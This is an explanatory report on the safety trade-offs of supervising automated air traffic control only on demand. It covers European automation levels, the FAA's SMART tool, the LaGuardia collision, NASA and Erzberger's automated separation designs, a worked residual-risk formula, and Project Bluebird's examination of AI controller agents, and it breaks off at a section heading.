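# On-demand human supervision of automated air traffic control: the safety trade-offs

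## What does it mean to supervise air traffic control only on demand?

On-demand supervision is a proposed form of air traffic control in which an automated system, often one that uses AI, manages traffic by itself. Human controllers step in only when the system alerts them or the need otherwise becomes apparent. Under continuous monitoring, automation also acts, but a controller watches all the time and may override it. No on-demand system is publicly known to separate airliners in routine service. So far there are only plans, simulations and trials, along with tools that give people advice.

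On-demand supervision fits en-route control best. En-route controllers handle aircraft that are cruising, climbing to cruising altitude or descending from it, and this traffic follows more regular patterns than traffic near an airport.

### The work of an en-route controller

Air traffic services divide airspace into sectors, blocks with fixed sides and often a floor and a ceiling. A long flight crosses many sectors and spends perhaps ten or twenty minutes in each. In Europe, two controllers usually share a busy sector. The planning controller looks ahead to aircraft that have not yet arrived and agrees with controllers in neighbouring sectors on the height and point at which each will enter and leave. The executive controller watches the radar picture and talks to the pilots. In quiet hours, one person may do both jobs.

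Controllers' first duty is to keep aircraft at least the separation minimum apart. En route, this is commonly 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. Either is enough, so one airliner may pass directly over another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the minimum both horizontally and vertically. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation. Controllers find conflicts by comparing aircraft's heights, tracks and speeds, and many centres have software that searches for them up to about twenty minutes ahead.

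The executive controller resolves a conflict by issuing a clearance, which tells the pilot to fly a certain height, heading, speed or route. The pilot repeats it, and the controller checks this readback for mistakes, because a pilot who has misheard one digit may climb into another aircraft's path. Where the aircraft and the centre both have data link, the pilot and controller can exchange these messages as text. Near the sector boundary, the controller hands the aircraft over to the next sector. The next sector accepts it, and the pilot changes to that sector's radio frequency.

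Safety nets are separate systems that back up the controllers with a last warning. On the ground, short-term conflict alert compares radar tracks and warns the controller when two aircraft seem about to breach the minimum separation. It usually predicts up to about two minutes ahead, but a sudden turn or climb can make the warning much shorter. In the air, the collision avoidance system (commonly TCAS II) uses signals from nearby aircraft and works independently of ground systems. At cruising altitudes, it alerts pilots to a threat about 48 seconds before the closest approach and instructs them to climb or descend about 35 seconds before. Both times are shorter at lower altitudes. Pilots follow this instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's. The airborne system is designed to prevent collisions and doesn't apply the 5-mile rule, so it may give no instruction when two aircraft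 will pass a few miles apart.

### One conflict under three designs

Take two airliners at 35,000 feet, both flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, on tracks that cross at a right angle. One will reach the crossing point 30 seconds before the other. If nobody acts they will pass about 2.8 nautical miles apart. Ten minutes before the crossing, some 116 nautical miles still lie between them, and a turn of five degrees by the later aircraft, so that it passes behind, widens the gap to nearly 8 miles. The same turn two minutes before the crossing gives only about 4 miles, which is still a loss of separation. (These sums ignore wind and the seconds an aircraft needs to turn.)

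When a controller makes the decisions with advice from software, the software flags two aircraft in conflict and shows which turns or height changes would resolve it. The controller picks one, instructs the pilot, listens to the readback and checks on the radar that the aircraft complies. She has been following both flights since they entered her sector. If the software misses the conflict, she may well find it herself, because searching for conflicts is still her job.

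Under continuous monitoring, the automation chooses the turn, sends it by data link and checks the reply. The controller sees the planned turn and can override it, for instance if she knows the crew has just asked to avoid a storm on that side. She has to judge a solution she did not work out, and do it while a better one is still possible.

With on-demand supervision, the automation takes the same steps, but the controller may be looking after another sector or doing other work. On a normal day, no human intervenes in the conflict. The system calls the controller if, for example, an aircraft does not answer the data link or thunderstorms block every turn the automation is allowed to use. The automation is designed for declared conditions of traffic, weather, equipment and airspace, called its operational design domain, and a line of storms can push the traffic outside it. When the system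 calls, the controller has to find out which two aircraft are converging, what instructions they already have and which other aircraft are nearby before she can give an instruction.

A takeover is the transfer of control from the automation to a human controller. Takeover time is the time from the first sign that a human is needed until the controller gives an aircraft an effective instruction. Time available is the time from that same sign until aircraft would lose separation if nobody acted. If takeover time is longer than time available, the controller acts too late to prevent the loss of separation.

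### What brings the human in

Designers rely most on a call from the system to trigger supervision. The call alerts the controller to a problem and, in a good design, shows where to look. The system can make this call only if it detects the problem, so the controller gets no call in a silent failure, where the automation goes wrong without detecting it.

The controller may also notice a problem without being prompted, such as a track that bends the wrong way or an aircraft still level when it should be climbing. This can catch a silent failure, but only if the controller is watching the traffic and has enough situation awareness (a grasp of where the aircraft are, what they are doing and what will happen next) to see that something is wrong. Continuous monitoring depends on controllers noticing problems this way. On-demand supervision gives up most of this ability and does not rely on any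 watching the controller still does.

Reports can also come from outside, as when a pilot asks why the centre has cleared him towards traffic he can see on his display, or a neighbouring sector telephones about an aircraft arriving at the wrong height. These reports don't depend on the automation detecting its own errors, but they need to reach a person with authority to act, and they tend to come when the problem is already close. A short-term conflict alert is also separate from the automation, but it too relies on a controller to respond, and one who was busy elsewhere would have two minutes or less left when she began to take over.

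### The European scale

The 2025 edition of the European ATM Master Plan, Europe's official plan for air traffic management (ATM), sorts these designs by the role left to the human. The scale appears in an appendix, the *Automation roadmap*, by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership of public bodies and industry that steers European research in the field. The partnership wrote the scale to line up with the AI levels of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Those levels run from assistance to a human (Level 1) through human–AI teaming (Level 2) to advanced automation (Level 3), and each is split into A and B. The pairing in the last column below comes from comparing the definitions.

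| Master Plan level and human role | Who decides and who acts | Closest EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, enhanced decision-maker | Automation lays out the feasible options; the human makes every decision | 1B |
| Level 2, director | Automation works out the best solution; the human improves it where necessary and has the final say | 2A |
| Level 3, supervisor | The human chooses which tasks or aircraft the automation handles, oversees it and can override it | 2B |
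| Level 4, safeguarder | The system works autonomously within its design limits and suggests a lower level when it risks leaving them | 3A |
| No role among the four | Automation decides and acts without human supervision | 3B |

At Levels 1 and 2, the system advises a controller, who makes the decisions, and at Level 3 a human monitors it continuously. On-demand supervision belongs at Level 4, which corresponds to EASA's Level 3A, where a human can still step in after an alert. It does not extend to EASA's Level 3B, where there is no human to call. The second version of EASA's concept paper on machine learning does not cover on-demand supervision, because it addresses only EASA's Levels 1 and 2 and leaves Level 3 to a later document.

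The Level 4 definition doesn't specify how closely a human must watch the traffic. It says the system operates fully autonomously "under the supervision of the human". Read strictly, that means somebody supervises throughout, and Level 4 is continuous monitoring with fewer decisions to make. Yet in the same roadmap the SESAR Joint Undertaking writes that automation faced with something too complex "will request the human operator to supervise its operation", which suggests that the operator was not already supervising. The roadmap gives no figure for how often a safeguarder should look at the traffic or how many sectors one person may cover. The safety of the design depends on these details, and two centres could both claim Level 4 even if the controller at one watched the screen and the controller at the other did unrelated work.

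The definition is just as vague about returning control to a human. A system at risk of leaving its design limits "suggests" a move to Level 3 or lower, but the definition doesn't specify what happens if the human refuses or does not answer. Level 3 also depends on a controller who knows the traffic well enough to choose which aircraft to leave to the automation. A controller who moves there from Level 4 at a bad moment may not know the traffic that well.

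The plan is also in some tension over which situations are left to people. The roadmap describes automation that handles both normal and abnormal situations in certain phases of flight, with humans handling whatever is too complex for it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Key transformation levers*, another part of the plan, says people are to act flexibly "especially in non-nominal situations". If both hold, people would handle only the rare cases that are too complex for a system designed to deal with abnormal events.

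Under the plan, European air traffic management should operate at Level 0, below any of the four roles, by 2030, with machine learning gradually introduced in flow management, control and airport work. By 2035 it should reach Level 2, with the help of speech recognition, better trajectory prediction and tools that guide the controller's attention. By 2045 it should work at Level 4 for certain phases of flight, and drop to lower levels whenever the situation falls outside the system's scope. Between 2035 and 2045, Europe would therefore go from a controller with the final say on each solution to a controller on call. The plan sets no separate date for Level 3, the stage at which people could learn how well they supervise automation that acts.

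These targets come from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, whose task is to bring the change about, so they are better evidence of its intentions than of likely dates. It also expects controllers' work to change by then. Voice would no longer be the main means of communication, and a controller's competence would depend more on operating the system than on knowing particular sectors, so one person could serve a wider area. A controller who knows the sector less well and hears little radio traffic has fewer cues to start from when asked to take over.

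### SMART in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates and runs air traffic control in the United States, launched the best-known new AI tool in air traffic around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the software analyses airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, predicts traffic flows, and helps the FAA and airlines agree on routes and departure times before flights leave. The FAA calls it a planning layer, and controllers remain responsible for separation, so it is not an example of on-demand supervision.

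The main argument for the tool is efficiency. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford argues that controllers already keep the airspace safe by separating aircraft at every stage, but that traffic planning is badly organised. Some of the public confusion probably comes from the word "conflict", which the FAA also uses for clashes of schedule and capacity. Officials have also described the tool differently. Travel Tomorrow quoted Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy in April 2026 as saying that a controller would get a notice to adjust a flight path an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict. In later accounts, the advice goes to traffic managers, who balance demand across the whole airspace. Even in Duffy's version, the warning would come long before the aircraft reached the sector where they would meet.

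A recommendation passes through several people before it affects a flight. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington review the output and send scheduling recommendations to the national command center in Virginia. From there, the recommendations go to local facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them. On the European scale, this process is closest to the flow-management support that the Master Plan foresees for 2030 at Level 0.

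The supplier, Air Space Intelligence, holds an $875 million, 12-year contract. Its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the project "is not about automating air traffic control" and that the machine never makes a decision. The controllers' union, NATCA, said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not comment on the effect on its members. Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, called SMART another tool in the toolbox and doubted that it would do much about bigger problems such as the shortage of controllers.

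Politicians have been harsher. Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as guinea pigs for an unproven system, though a talk with Bedford eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight.

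The FAA did the opposite. In mid-September, Duffy had spoken of "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Eight weeks later, on 10 November, the agency extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centers. It reported early results of 180 rerouted flights, or three or four a day since the launch, which saved an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. These are the agency's own figures, and they measure efficiency rather than safety.

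Three days after the expansion the FAA stopped departures across the country for several hours. The cause was a telecommunications failure. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026), Bedford traced it to a contractor's technician who was installing a router in Arkansas. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor on the ground that it does not feed information directly into the control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. Nothing published contradicts that, but the coincidence sharpened the argument. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats under Representative Rick Larsen wrote that they had seen no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated the tool. They also asked what would keep traffic control reliable if SMART itself failed, as CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm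 at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* relates. Officials maintain that phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion, in the account of Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* covers the latest public exchange, at a House hearing on 1 December. Bedford told the aviation subcommittee that the FAA was still validating SMART, now with airlines that wanted help choosing routes for their flight plans, and that it ran separately from the systems in towers and en-route centers. Lawmakers had pointed out that the nationwide expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. In response to the assurance that SMART has no tactical role, Larsen said the main aviation unions should be confirming this if it were true, but he was hearing the opposite from them. Representative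 Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks had shown the tool was ready for expansion. Bedford replied that a safety officer was working inside the project and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmark.

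## How could taking controllers out of routine work make flying safer?

The idea of letting software separate aircraft is much older than SMART. Erzberger, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, made a detailed case for it in *Transforming the NAS* (2004). He started from the limits of human attention, estimating that a controller can safely monitor about 15 aircraft in a sector, although the separation minimum alone would allow several times as many. Air traffic centres had long handled growth by dividing sectors into smaller ones. Erzberger argued that this was helping less and less over busy regions such as the north-eastern United States, because each new boundary adds coordination and a controller needs a certain amount of room to turn an aircraft.

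Software has no such limit. It can compare every pair of aircraft at each radar update, about every 12 seconds, and it works at the same rate day and night. Doubling the traffic from fifteen aircraft to thirty raises the number of pairs from 105 to 435. Controllers cope by learning which pairs matter and setting the rest aside, which they do less well when tired or distracted. Erzberger also expected data link to reduce the errors that controllers and pilots make when they talk by radio.

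Before the midair collision near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, a tower controller was working a combined position that handled helicopters as well as airliner arrivals and departures. In a board presentation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that combining the positions had increased the controller's workload and reduced situation awareness. The controller felt "a little overwhelmed" some 10 to 15 minutes before the accident. The traffic became manageable when one or two helicopters left, then grew again about 90 seconds before the collision.

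Under Erzberger's scheme, controllers would hand over routine separation to automation and spend their time on unusual events and on traffic flows around changing weather. They would separate by hand any aircraft that had lost its data link or had a failure on board. This division of work is the most attractive part of the argument because it gives people the tasks that need judgement, provided they still know the traffic well enough to exercise it.

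US Transportation Secretary Duffy acknowledges human error but does not treat it as a reason to replace controllers with AI. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, he said that the people who manage the airspace can make mistakes and that he wanted to give them more tools. He answered "hell no" when asked whether AI would manage the airspace instead.

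### Too few controllers, or too little time at the screen

Staff shortages make the argument more pressing, though the size of the American shortage depends on whether one counts trainees. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* sets a target of 12,563 controllers. The agency had about 11,000 fully certified controllers in April 2026 and another 4,000 in training, of whom about 1,000 had already certified elsewhere and were learning a new facility. En-route centres, where on-demand supervision would fit best, were 14% short of their target in September 2025, with 4,362 certified controllers instead of 5,068.

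AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Plan* (2026) reported that the national target was 14,633 a year earlier. Most of the cut comes from a change in how the FAA allows for leave, training and other time away from traffic. It multiplies the number of controllers it needs on duty by a factor, which it lowered from 2.14 to 1.87. If the target moves in proportion, this alone would lower it to about 12,800. The controllers' union disputes the new model and told Flying magazine that it had no say in it.

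Overtime for FAA controllers rose from 1.7% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, when it cost $259 million, and the agency warns that chronic overtime leads to fatigue and burnout. Yet the average time a controller spends handling traffic in an eight-hour shift fell from 4.68 hours in 2008 to 4.01 in 2025. The FAA makes rosters by hand, and it believes scheduling software could raise that average above five hours, enough to meet its staffing target. If the agency is right, it can close its staffing gap without automating the separation of aircraft. But it is unclear whether five hours of handling traffic would tire controllers less than four hours plus overtime.

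In Europe, where national providers hire their own controllers, the shortage is less clearly linked to safety problems. Finck's *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams* attributes it to staff cuts during the pandemic and to bans on recruitment and training in 2020 and 2021. The shortage became plain in 2022, even though European flights were still 16.9% below their 2019 level. Finck, who works at the German Aerospace Center, knew of no serious European incident attributable to overloaded controllers. He suggests that the slow return of traffic may be one reason. Another is probably that a centre short of staff can accept fewer flights, which delays passengers but limits the controllers' workload. The FAA describes a similar choice when it lacks controllers. It can reduce traffic, use more overtime or do some of both.

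European interest in automation therefore has more to do with capacity than with accidents. Finck wants to pair one human with a "digital controller" that would start by handling aircraft in level flight with no conflicts, and later resolve simple conflicts by itself. The human would still handle climbing and descending traffic and see every decision the machine makes. This is continuous monitoring, which requires less of the automation than on-demand supervision does.

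### The LaGuardia collision

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 other people went to hospital, six with serious injuries. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) reconstructs the last minutes before the collision from radio recordings, tracking data and video.

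The tower had its normal staffing for that shift, two controllers with 18 and 19 years of experience. The local controller handled the runways. The second controller was in charge of the tower and directed ground traffic, including an aircraft that night with two rejected take-offs and then an emergency near one of the terminals. While the second controller coordinated the emergency, the local controller covered both radio frequencies.

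At 23:35:07 the local controller cleared the jet to land. Seven emergency vehicles were by then preparing to cross the same runway, but another transmission drowned out their first call. At 23:37:04 the controller cleared them to cross, when the jet was about 130 feet above the ground and 4,400 feet from the crossing point. The controller then gave another aircraft a taxi instruction and, immediately afterwards, told the leading truck to stop. That was eight seconds after the clearance to cross, and the controller repeated the order eight seconds later. A firefighter in the truck heard "stop stop stop" but did not at first know who it was for. The collision happened about 20 seconds after the clearance to cross.

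One controller working two frequencies had given two incompatible clearances within two minutes while their only colleague handled an emergency. This fits the claim that overload causes errors, but the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters that major accidents rarely, if ever, come from a single failure (Wilder, 2026, *ASDE-X Failed To Alert in LaGuardia Runway Collision*). She also asked why two controllers should do the work of several at such a busy airport (Michigan Public, 2026). The tower was close to its staffing target of 37 in September 2025, with 32 certified controllers and seven more in training, so how the night shift was staffed may matter more here than how many controllers the tower employed.

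The accident is weaker evidence for automation, because LaGuardia already had automation meant to prevent it. The airport's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar with signals from transponders and alerts the tower when it predicts a conflict on a runway. None of the fire and rescue vehicles carried a transponder, and they stood so close together that their radar returns kept merging and separating. The system showed two targets for seven vehicles. It could not establish reliable tracks, so it failed silently, predicting no conflict and giving no alert. The system also controls red lights that warn drivers off the runway. These worked, coming on before the controller cleared the truck and going out only about three seconds before the collision. By then the truck had driven past the first of them.

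A machine in charge of the runway would have needed to locate the vehicles without the same missing transponder signals. Software that compared clearances instead of radar tracks might have caught the contradiction at once, but only if it had received both spoken instructions in a form it could use. The LaGuardia collision also involved ground vehicles and a margin of seconds, whereas two cruising airliners on crossing tracks usually leave minutes. The collision therefore supports the first half of the safety case, about what an overloaded person may do, but doesn't show whether a computer would have done better.

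### Erzberger's design and its independent backup

Erzberger designed the Advanced Airspace Concept with the possibility of software failure in mind. Its main program, the Automated Trajectory Server, searches for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. When it finds one, it computes a new route that avoids the other aircraft, creates no further conflict and brings the flight back to its original plan. It sends the route by data link, the pilot replies "will comply", and the server updates its record of all agreed routes. The exchange should normally take less than two minutes. Pilots and controllers can also propose changes, but no change takes effect until the server has checked and approved it.

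He expected the server to grow to more than a million lines of code, too many to verify to the standard a safety-critical system needs. So he added a much smaller program, the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE), which he estimated at 20,000 lines. It runs on separate computers and shares no software with the server. TSAFE looks only three or four minutes ahead and mainly issues two kinds of instruction: a turn to a heading, or a climb or descent to a set height. It waits until loss of separation is perhaps one or two minutes away before sending an instruction, in case the server finds a better solution. The manoeuvre keeps the aircraft clear for about four minutes, long enough for the server to try again.

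TSAFE also searches more thoroughly than an ordinary short-term conflict alert. It projects two paths for each aircraft, one continuing its present motion and one following its flight plan, and checks all four combinations for every pair of aircraft. For example, one aircraft may be descending towards 36,000 feet while another cruises directly below at 35,000 feet. Their flight plans don't conflict, but the first aircraft will descend through the second's altitude if it continues its present motion, so TSAFE can warn that it must level off to avoid a conflict. Erzberger reported that some of the most severe losses of separation had begun this way, often after a misunderstanding between pilot and controller. When he and his colleagues replayed recorded losses of separation, TSAFE gave earlier warnings and missed fewer cases than the FAA's conflict alert.

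That replay is the strongest safety evidence in his paper, but it supports giving controllers a better warning as much as replacing them. Erzberger recommended adding the method to the existing system. The 2008 paper *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* similarly proposes TSAFE as an independent system for resolving close-range conflicts while controllers remain in the loop, as a transitional step towards fuller automation.

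The larger claims are projections. Erzberger estimated that an early version of the concept would cut operational errors by 50% and a mature one by 90%. He based the 50% figure on TSAFE's performance and an estimate of the communication errors that data link would remove. The 90% figure came from a fault-tree analysis, which combines the assumed chances of individual failures into an overall risk. The FAA defined an operational error as a breach of separation for which it held a controller responsible. Once software is responsible for separation, some breaches could therefore drop out of the count without becoming rarer.

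The backup is also only partly independent. TSAFE has its own computers and code, but it relies on surveillance data and a data link, as the server does. A slower second link would cover a failure of the main one. If the surveillance data showed an aircraft in the wrong place, both programs could fail to detect a problem.

The design was also meant to handle more traffic, which competes with the goal of making flying safer. Erzberger wanted two or three times the traffic, with three to five conventional sectors merged into one. A system can use controllers' spare attention and better conflict detection to make each flight safer or to fit more flights in. Anyone who claims that automation reduces errors therefore has to state how much traffic it will handle.

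### What happened when controllers tried it

NASA's Ames centre tested versions of the concept with controllers in a series of simulations led largely by Thomas Prevot and Jeffrey Homola. In August 2007, Homola et al. (2008) asked four recently retired controllers and five students with aviation knowledge to work at one, two and three times normal traffic. The software detected all the conflicts, and the method of resolving them ranged from a human trying out new routes by hand to full automation. This was a part-task study, so the participants did only part of a controller's job.

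Another NASA simulation compared arrangements ranging from nearly present-day control to nearly full automation. The most automated arrangement performed best overall. It handled twice the peak traffic of the time, and controllers rated it highly acceptable. Separation violations still occurred, however. The result supports using automation to handle traffic that people could not manage alone, but it falls well short of the safety record that airline passengers expect.

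*A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) came closest to on-demand supervision. In the simulation, software handled both early and last-minute conflicts and passed any situation it could not resolve to the controllers. They managed these exceptions at two levels of traffic, with and without fixed arrival times. They also had to monitor the automation, so their work counts as continuous monitoring under this report's definitions.

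*Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) describes a simulation in early 2010 in which 15 active and recently retired controllers and supervisors ran a simulated control room over four afternoons. When many aircraft had to meet arrival times while storms were growing, more of them flew into storm cells (Prevot et al., 2011). Each task is manageable alone, but a turn that avoids a storm may make an aircraft miss its arrival time or bring it close to another flight. The team improved its tools and procedures and began to run the same scenarios again. It concluded that, with further refinement, automated separation could routinely allow traffic levels that were then out of reach. This conclusion is about throughput, and the need for further refinement matters because storms are among the conditions in which automation is most likely to need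 help.

Aircraft without data link cannot receive the software's instructions, so a controller must still speak to them. In *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*, Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues simulated airspace in which only some aircraft had data link, and raised the number without it from about 5 to 20 during each run. A controller with 20 such aircraft already has more than the 15 that Erzberger thought one person could safely monitor, even without counting the automated traffic around them.

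All these participants knew they were in an experiment and were at their screens to watch or manage the traffic. None of the simulations shows how a controller would perform after months of uneventful shifts, or when called away from other work.

### The remaining risk as a formula

A short formula shows what the safety claim needs in order to hold:

**Residual risk = f × [d(1 − r1) + (1 − d)(1 − r2)] × (1 − s)**

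- f is the rate at which situations arise that the automation cannot handle.
- d is the chance that the automation recognises such a situation and calls the controller.
- r1 is the chance that the controller recovers the situation after a call.
- r2 is the chance that the controller recovers it without one.
- s is the chance that a safety net prevents the worst when the human has not.

The first term in the square brackets covers calls that the controller answers too late or wrongly, and the second covers silent failures that she does not catch. The result is the rate of dangerous situations that no defence stops. Not all of them would end in a collision, because two aircraft on conflicting paths may still miss each other by chance. In Erzberger's design, TSAFE acts without a human, so it counts as part of the automation that determines f. Counting it again under s would make the rate look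 lower than it is.

The following values are invented to show how the formula behaves, and no one has measured them for a real system. Let f be 0.001 per sector-hour, or one situation per thousand hours of running a sector. Let d be 0.95, r1 0.99, r2 0.5 and s 0.9. Failed takeovers after a call contribute 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and silent failures contribute 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Multiplying their sum, 0.0345, by 0.001 and by 0.1 gives about 3.5 in a million per sector-hour. Silent failures account for about 72% of this, although they make up one in twenty of the situations.

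| Change to the invented values | Risk after a call, per million sector-hours | Risk from silent failures, per million sector-hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.45 |
| Every called takeover succeeds (r1 = 1) | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Controller catches most silent failures (r2 = 0.9) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Automation misses fewer of its own failures (d = 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
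| Controller is busy elsewhere (r2 = 0.1) | 0.95 | 4.50 | 5.45 |

With these numbers, perfect takeovers would remove little more than a quarter of the risk. Raising r2 from 0.5 to 0.9 would remove more than half, and so would automation that detected 99% of its own failures. A designer can make up for an inattentive controller with better self-detection, but only if the detection is that good. The real values depend on how quickly controllers can take over (r1), how much a controller with little to do still notices (r2) and how well the software detects its own limits (d).

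The formula's most generous assumption is that the safety nets work independently of whatever went wrong before. Bad surveillance data could mislead both the automation and the short-term conflict alert, much as a cluster of vehicles without transponders kept the alert at LaGuardia from working during the same emergency that was occupying the tower. If the safety net still works nine times in ten after a failed call but only half the time after a silent failure, the total rises from 3.45 to 13.45 per million sector-hours. The airborne collision avoidance system is less exposed to this kind of fault because it works without ground data.

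Whether 3.45 per million is good depends on the alternative. A fully staffed sector with too much traffic and the same safety net carries the same risk if its controllers leave one conflict uncorrected in about 29,000 sector-hours. If overload raises that rate to one in 10,000, the risk is 10 per million and on-demand supervision is almost three times safer. If lighter traffic lowers it to one in 100,000, the risk is 1 per million and the human team is more than three times safer. These rates are invented too, but they show why comparing automation with an overloaded sector favours automation. Fairer comparisons include the same sector with fewer flights, and the same automation with a controller who keeps watching.

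Extra traffic can also eliminate the safety advantage. If f grows with the number of aircraft pairs, going from 15 aircraft to 30 roughly doubles the risk to each flight, which removes more than half of the advantage over the overloaded sector. At 45 aircraft, three times the traffic and the top of Erzberger's range, each flight would face a slightly higher risk than with the overloaded controllers.

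## How well do AI systems control traffic today, and what can tests prove?

How often the automation meets a situation it cannot handle (f in the formula) depends first on how well it controls ordinary traffic. One of the few tests to judge this by the standards for human controllers comes from Project Bluebird, a research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the United Kingdom's main provider of air traffic control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two AI agents (programs that read the traffic situation and issue instructions by themselves). Neither passed the assessment, which was modelled on the first course for student controllers at NATS.

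### An examination for beginners

The course lasts five months. Students practise on about 30 simulator exercises, all set in a fictional sector called Medway, and then take exams on unseen exercises. Those who pass go on to advanced training, so the course is an early step towards a licence. The project team held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which parts of the course to test a machine on. It then rebuilt the exercises in BluebirdDT, the project's simulator, which also contains a detailed model of the airspace over London.

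Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor wrote a report on each run and marked four skills on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considered the reports together and graded each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in all four skills to pass. Candidates seldom fail for a small, isolated error, but they do for a pattern of errors.

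Hawk, the first agent, follows a decision tree. Its developers wrote the rules after interviewing experts, discussing practice runs with instructors and studying the training material. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, for example by turning two aircraft away from each other before they swap heights. A second set shortens routes and the time aircraft spend below their cruising height. Falcon, the second agent, treats each aircraft's path as a string of points with a height at each. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies these paths to find a set that separates the aircraft, brings them to their agreed exits and adds little distance to their routes. Neither agent learned its method from examples, as a neural network would.

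| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling (instructing aircraft effectively) | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination (keeping agreements with other sectors) | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

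Falcon did well at coordination because its developers had required every solution to meet the agreed exit. In January, Hawk let three aircraft miss their exit heights, one by enough to affect two other sectors. Its developers then changed the rules so that it found conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at the right height. Carvell and colleagues describe only three examination exercises, so Hawk probably resat the ones on which its developers had already received detailed comments, and the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

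The marks seem fairly reliable. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between the instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees. Another assessor might still decide a borderline case differently.

### How separation can hold without being ensured

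An agent can fail on safety even when its aircraft never lose separation. NATS teaches students to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing more. Falcon had no loss of separation in any exercise, but its assessor found several situations in which it had not ensured safety. Hawk also kept all its aircraft apart, but its assessor counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

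Suppose one airliner is cruising at 31,000 feet and another, at 25,000 feet, wants to climb to 35,000. Both cover 8 nautical miles a minute and will reach the point where their tracks cross in six minutes. An agent that expects a climb of 2,000 feet a minute may clear the second aircraft straight to 35,000 feet. If the aircraft climbs at that rate, it passes through 31,000 feet after three minutes, with the other still 34 nautical miles away, and the exercise ends without a loss of separation. But if it is heavy and climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, both aircraft reach the crossing point together at 31,000 feet. The agent could correct this during the climb if it detected the problem and the pilot received the new instruction. A well-taught student would clear the second aircraft to 30,000 feet first and let it continue climbing once the two had passed.

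This skill matters more with on-demand supervision than with a controller who stays at the screen. If the automation stops working just after a fail-safe clearance, the two aircraft remain separated while a human finds out what is happening. After the direct clearance, the human could have less than six minutes. Safety was the only skill in which Hawk was still unsatisfactory in August.

### What the examination left out

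The agents had an easier job than the students in several ways. They sent text instructions from a fixed list, so they did not have to understand a pilot's voice or catch a wrong readback. They could send several messages at once, whereas a radio frequency carries one speaker at a time. The agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance, and the examiners did not ask the agents to negotiate new ones. The team could switch off the wind for an agent that could not handle it. The simulator showed every controlled aircraft as though it had a working transponder, which removed the problem that made the alert fail at LaGuardia.

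The examination has no objectives on storms, emergencies or radio failure. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) report in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* that BluebirdDT users still have to set up such events by hand. Researchers can choose a setting that lets the simulated pilots misunderstand a clearance, but the examination was not designed to test how an agent copes when a crew does something other than what the agent instructed.

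Carvell and colleagues published grades and comments, but not the number of aircraft in each exercise or the share of conflicts that the agents solved. Readers therefore cannot compare Hawk's performance with the 15 aircraft that Erzberger thought one person could monitor. Pepper and colleagues write that current agents are close to human proficiency in routine scenarios, but this description is generous because the agents have not yet passed a beginners' examination in safety.

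### Mallard, JARVIS and other recent systems

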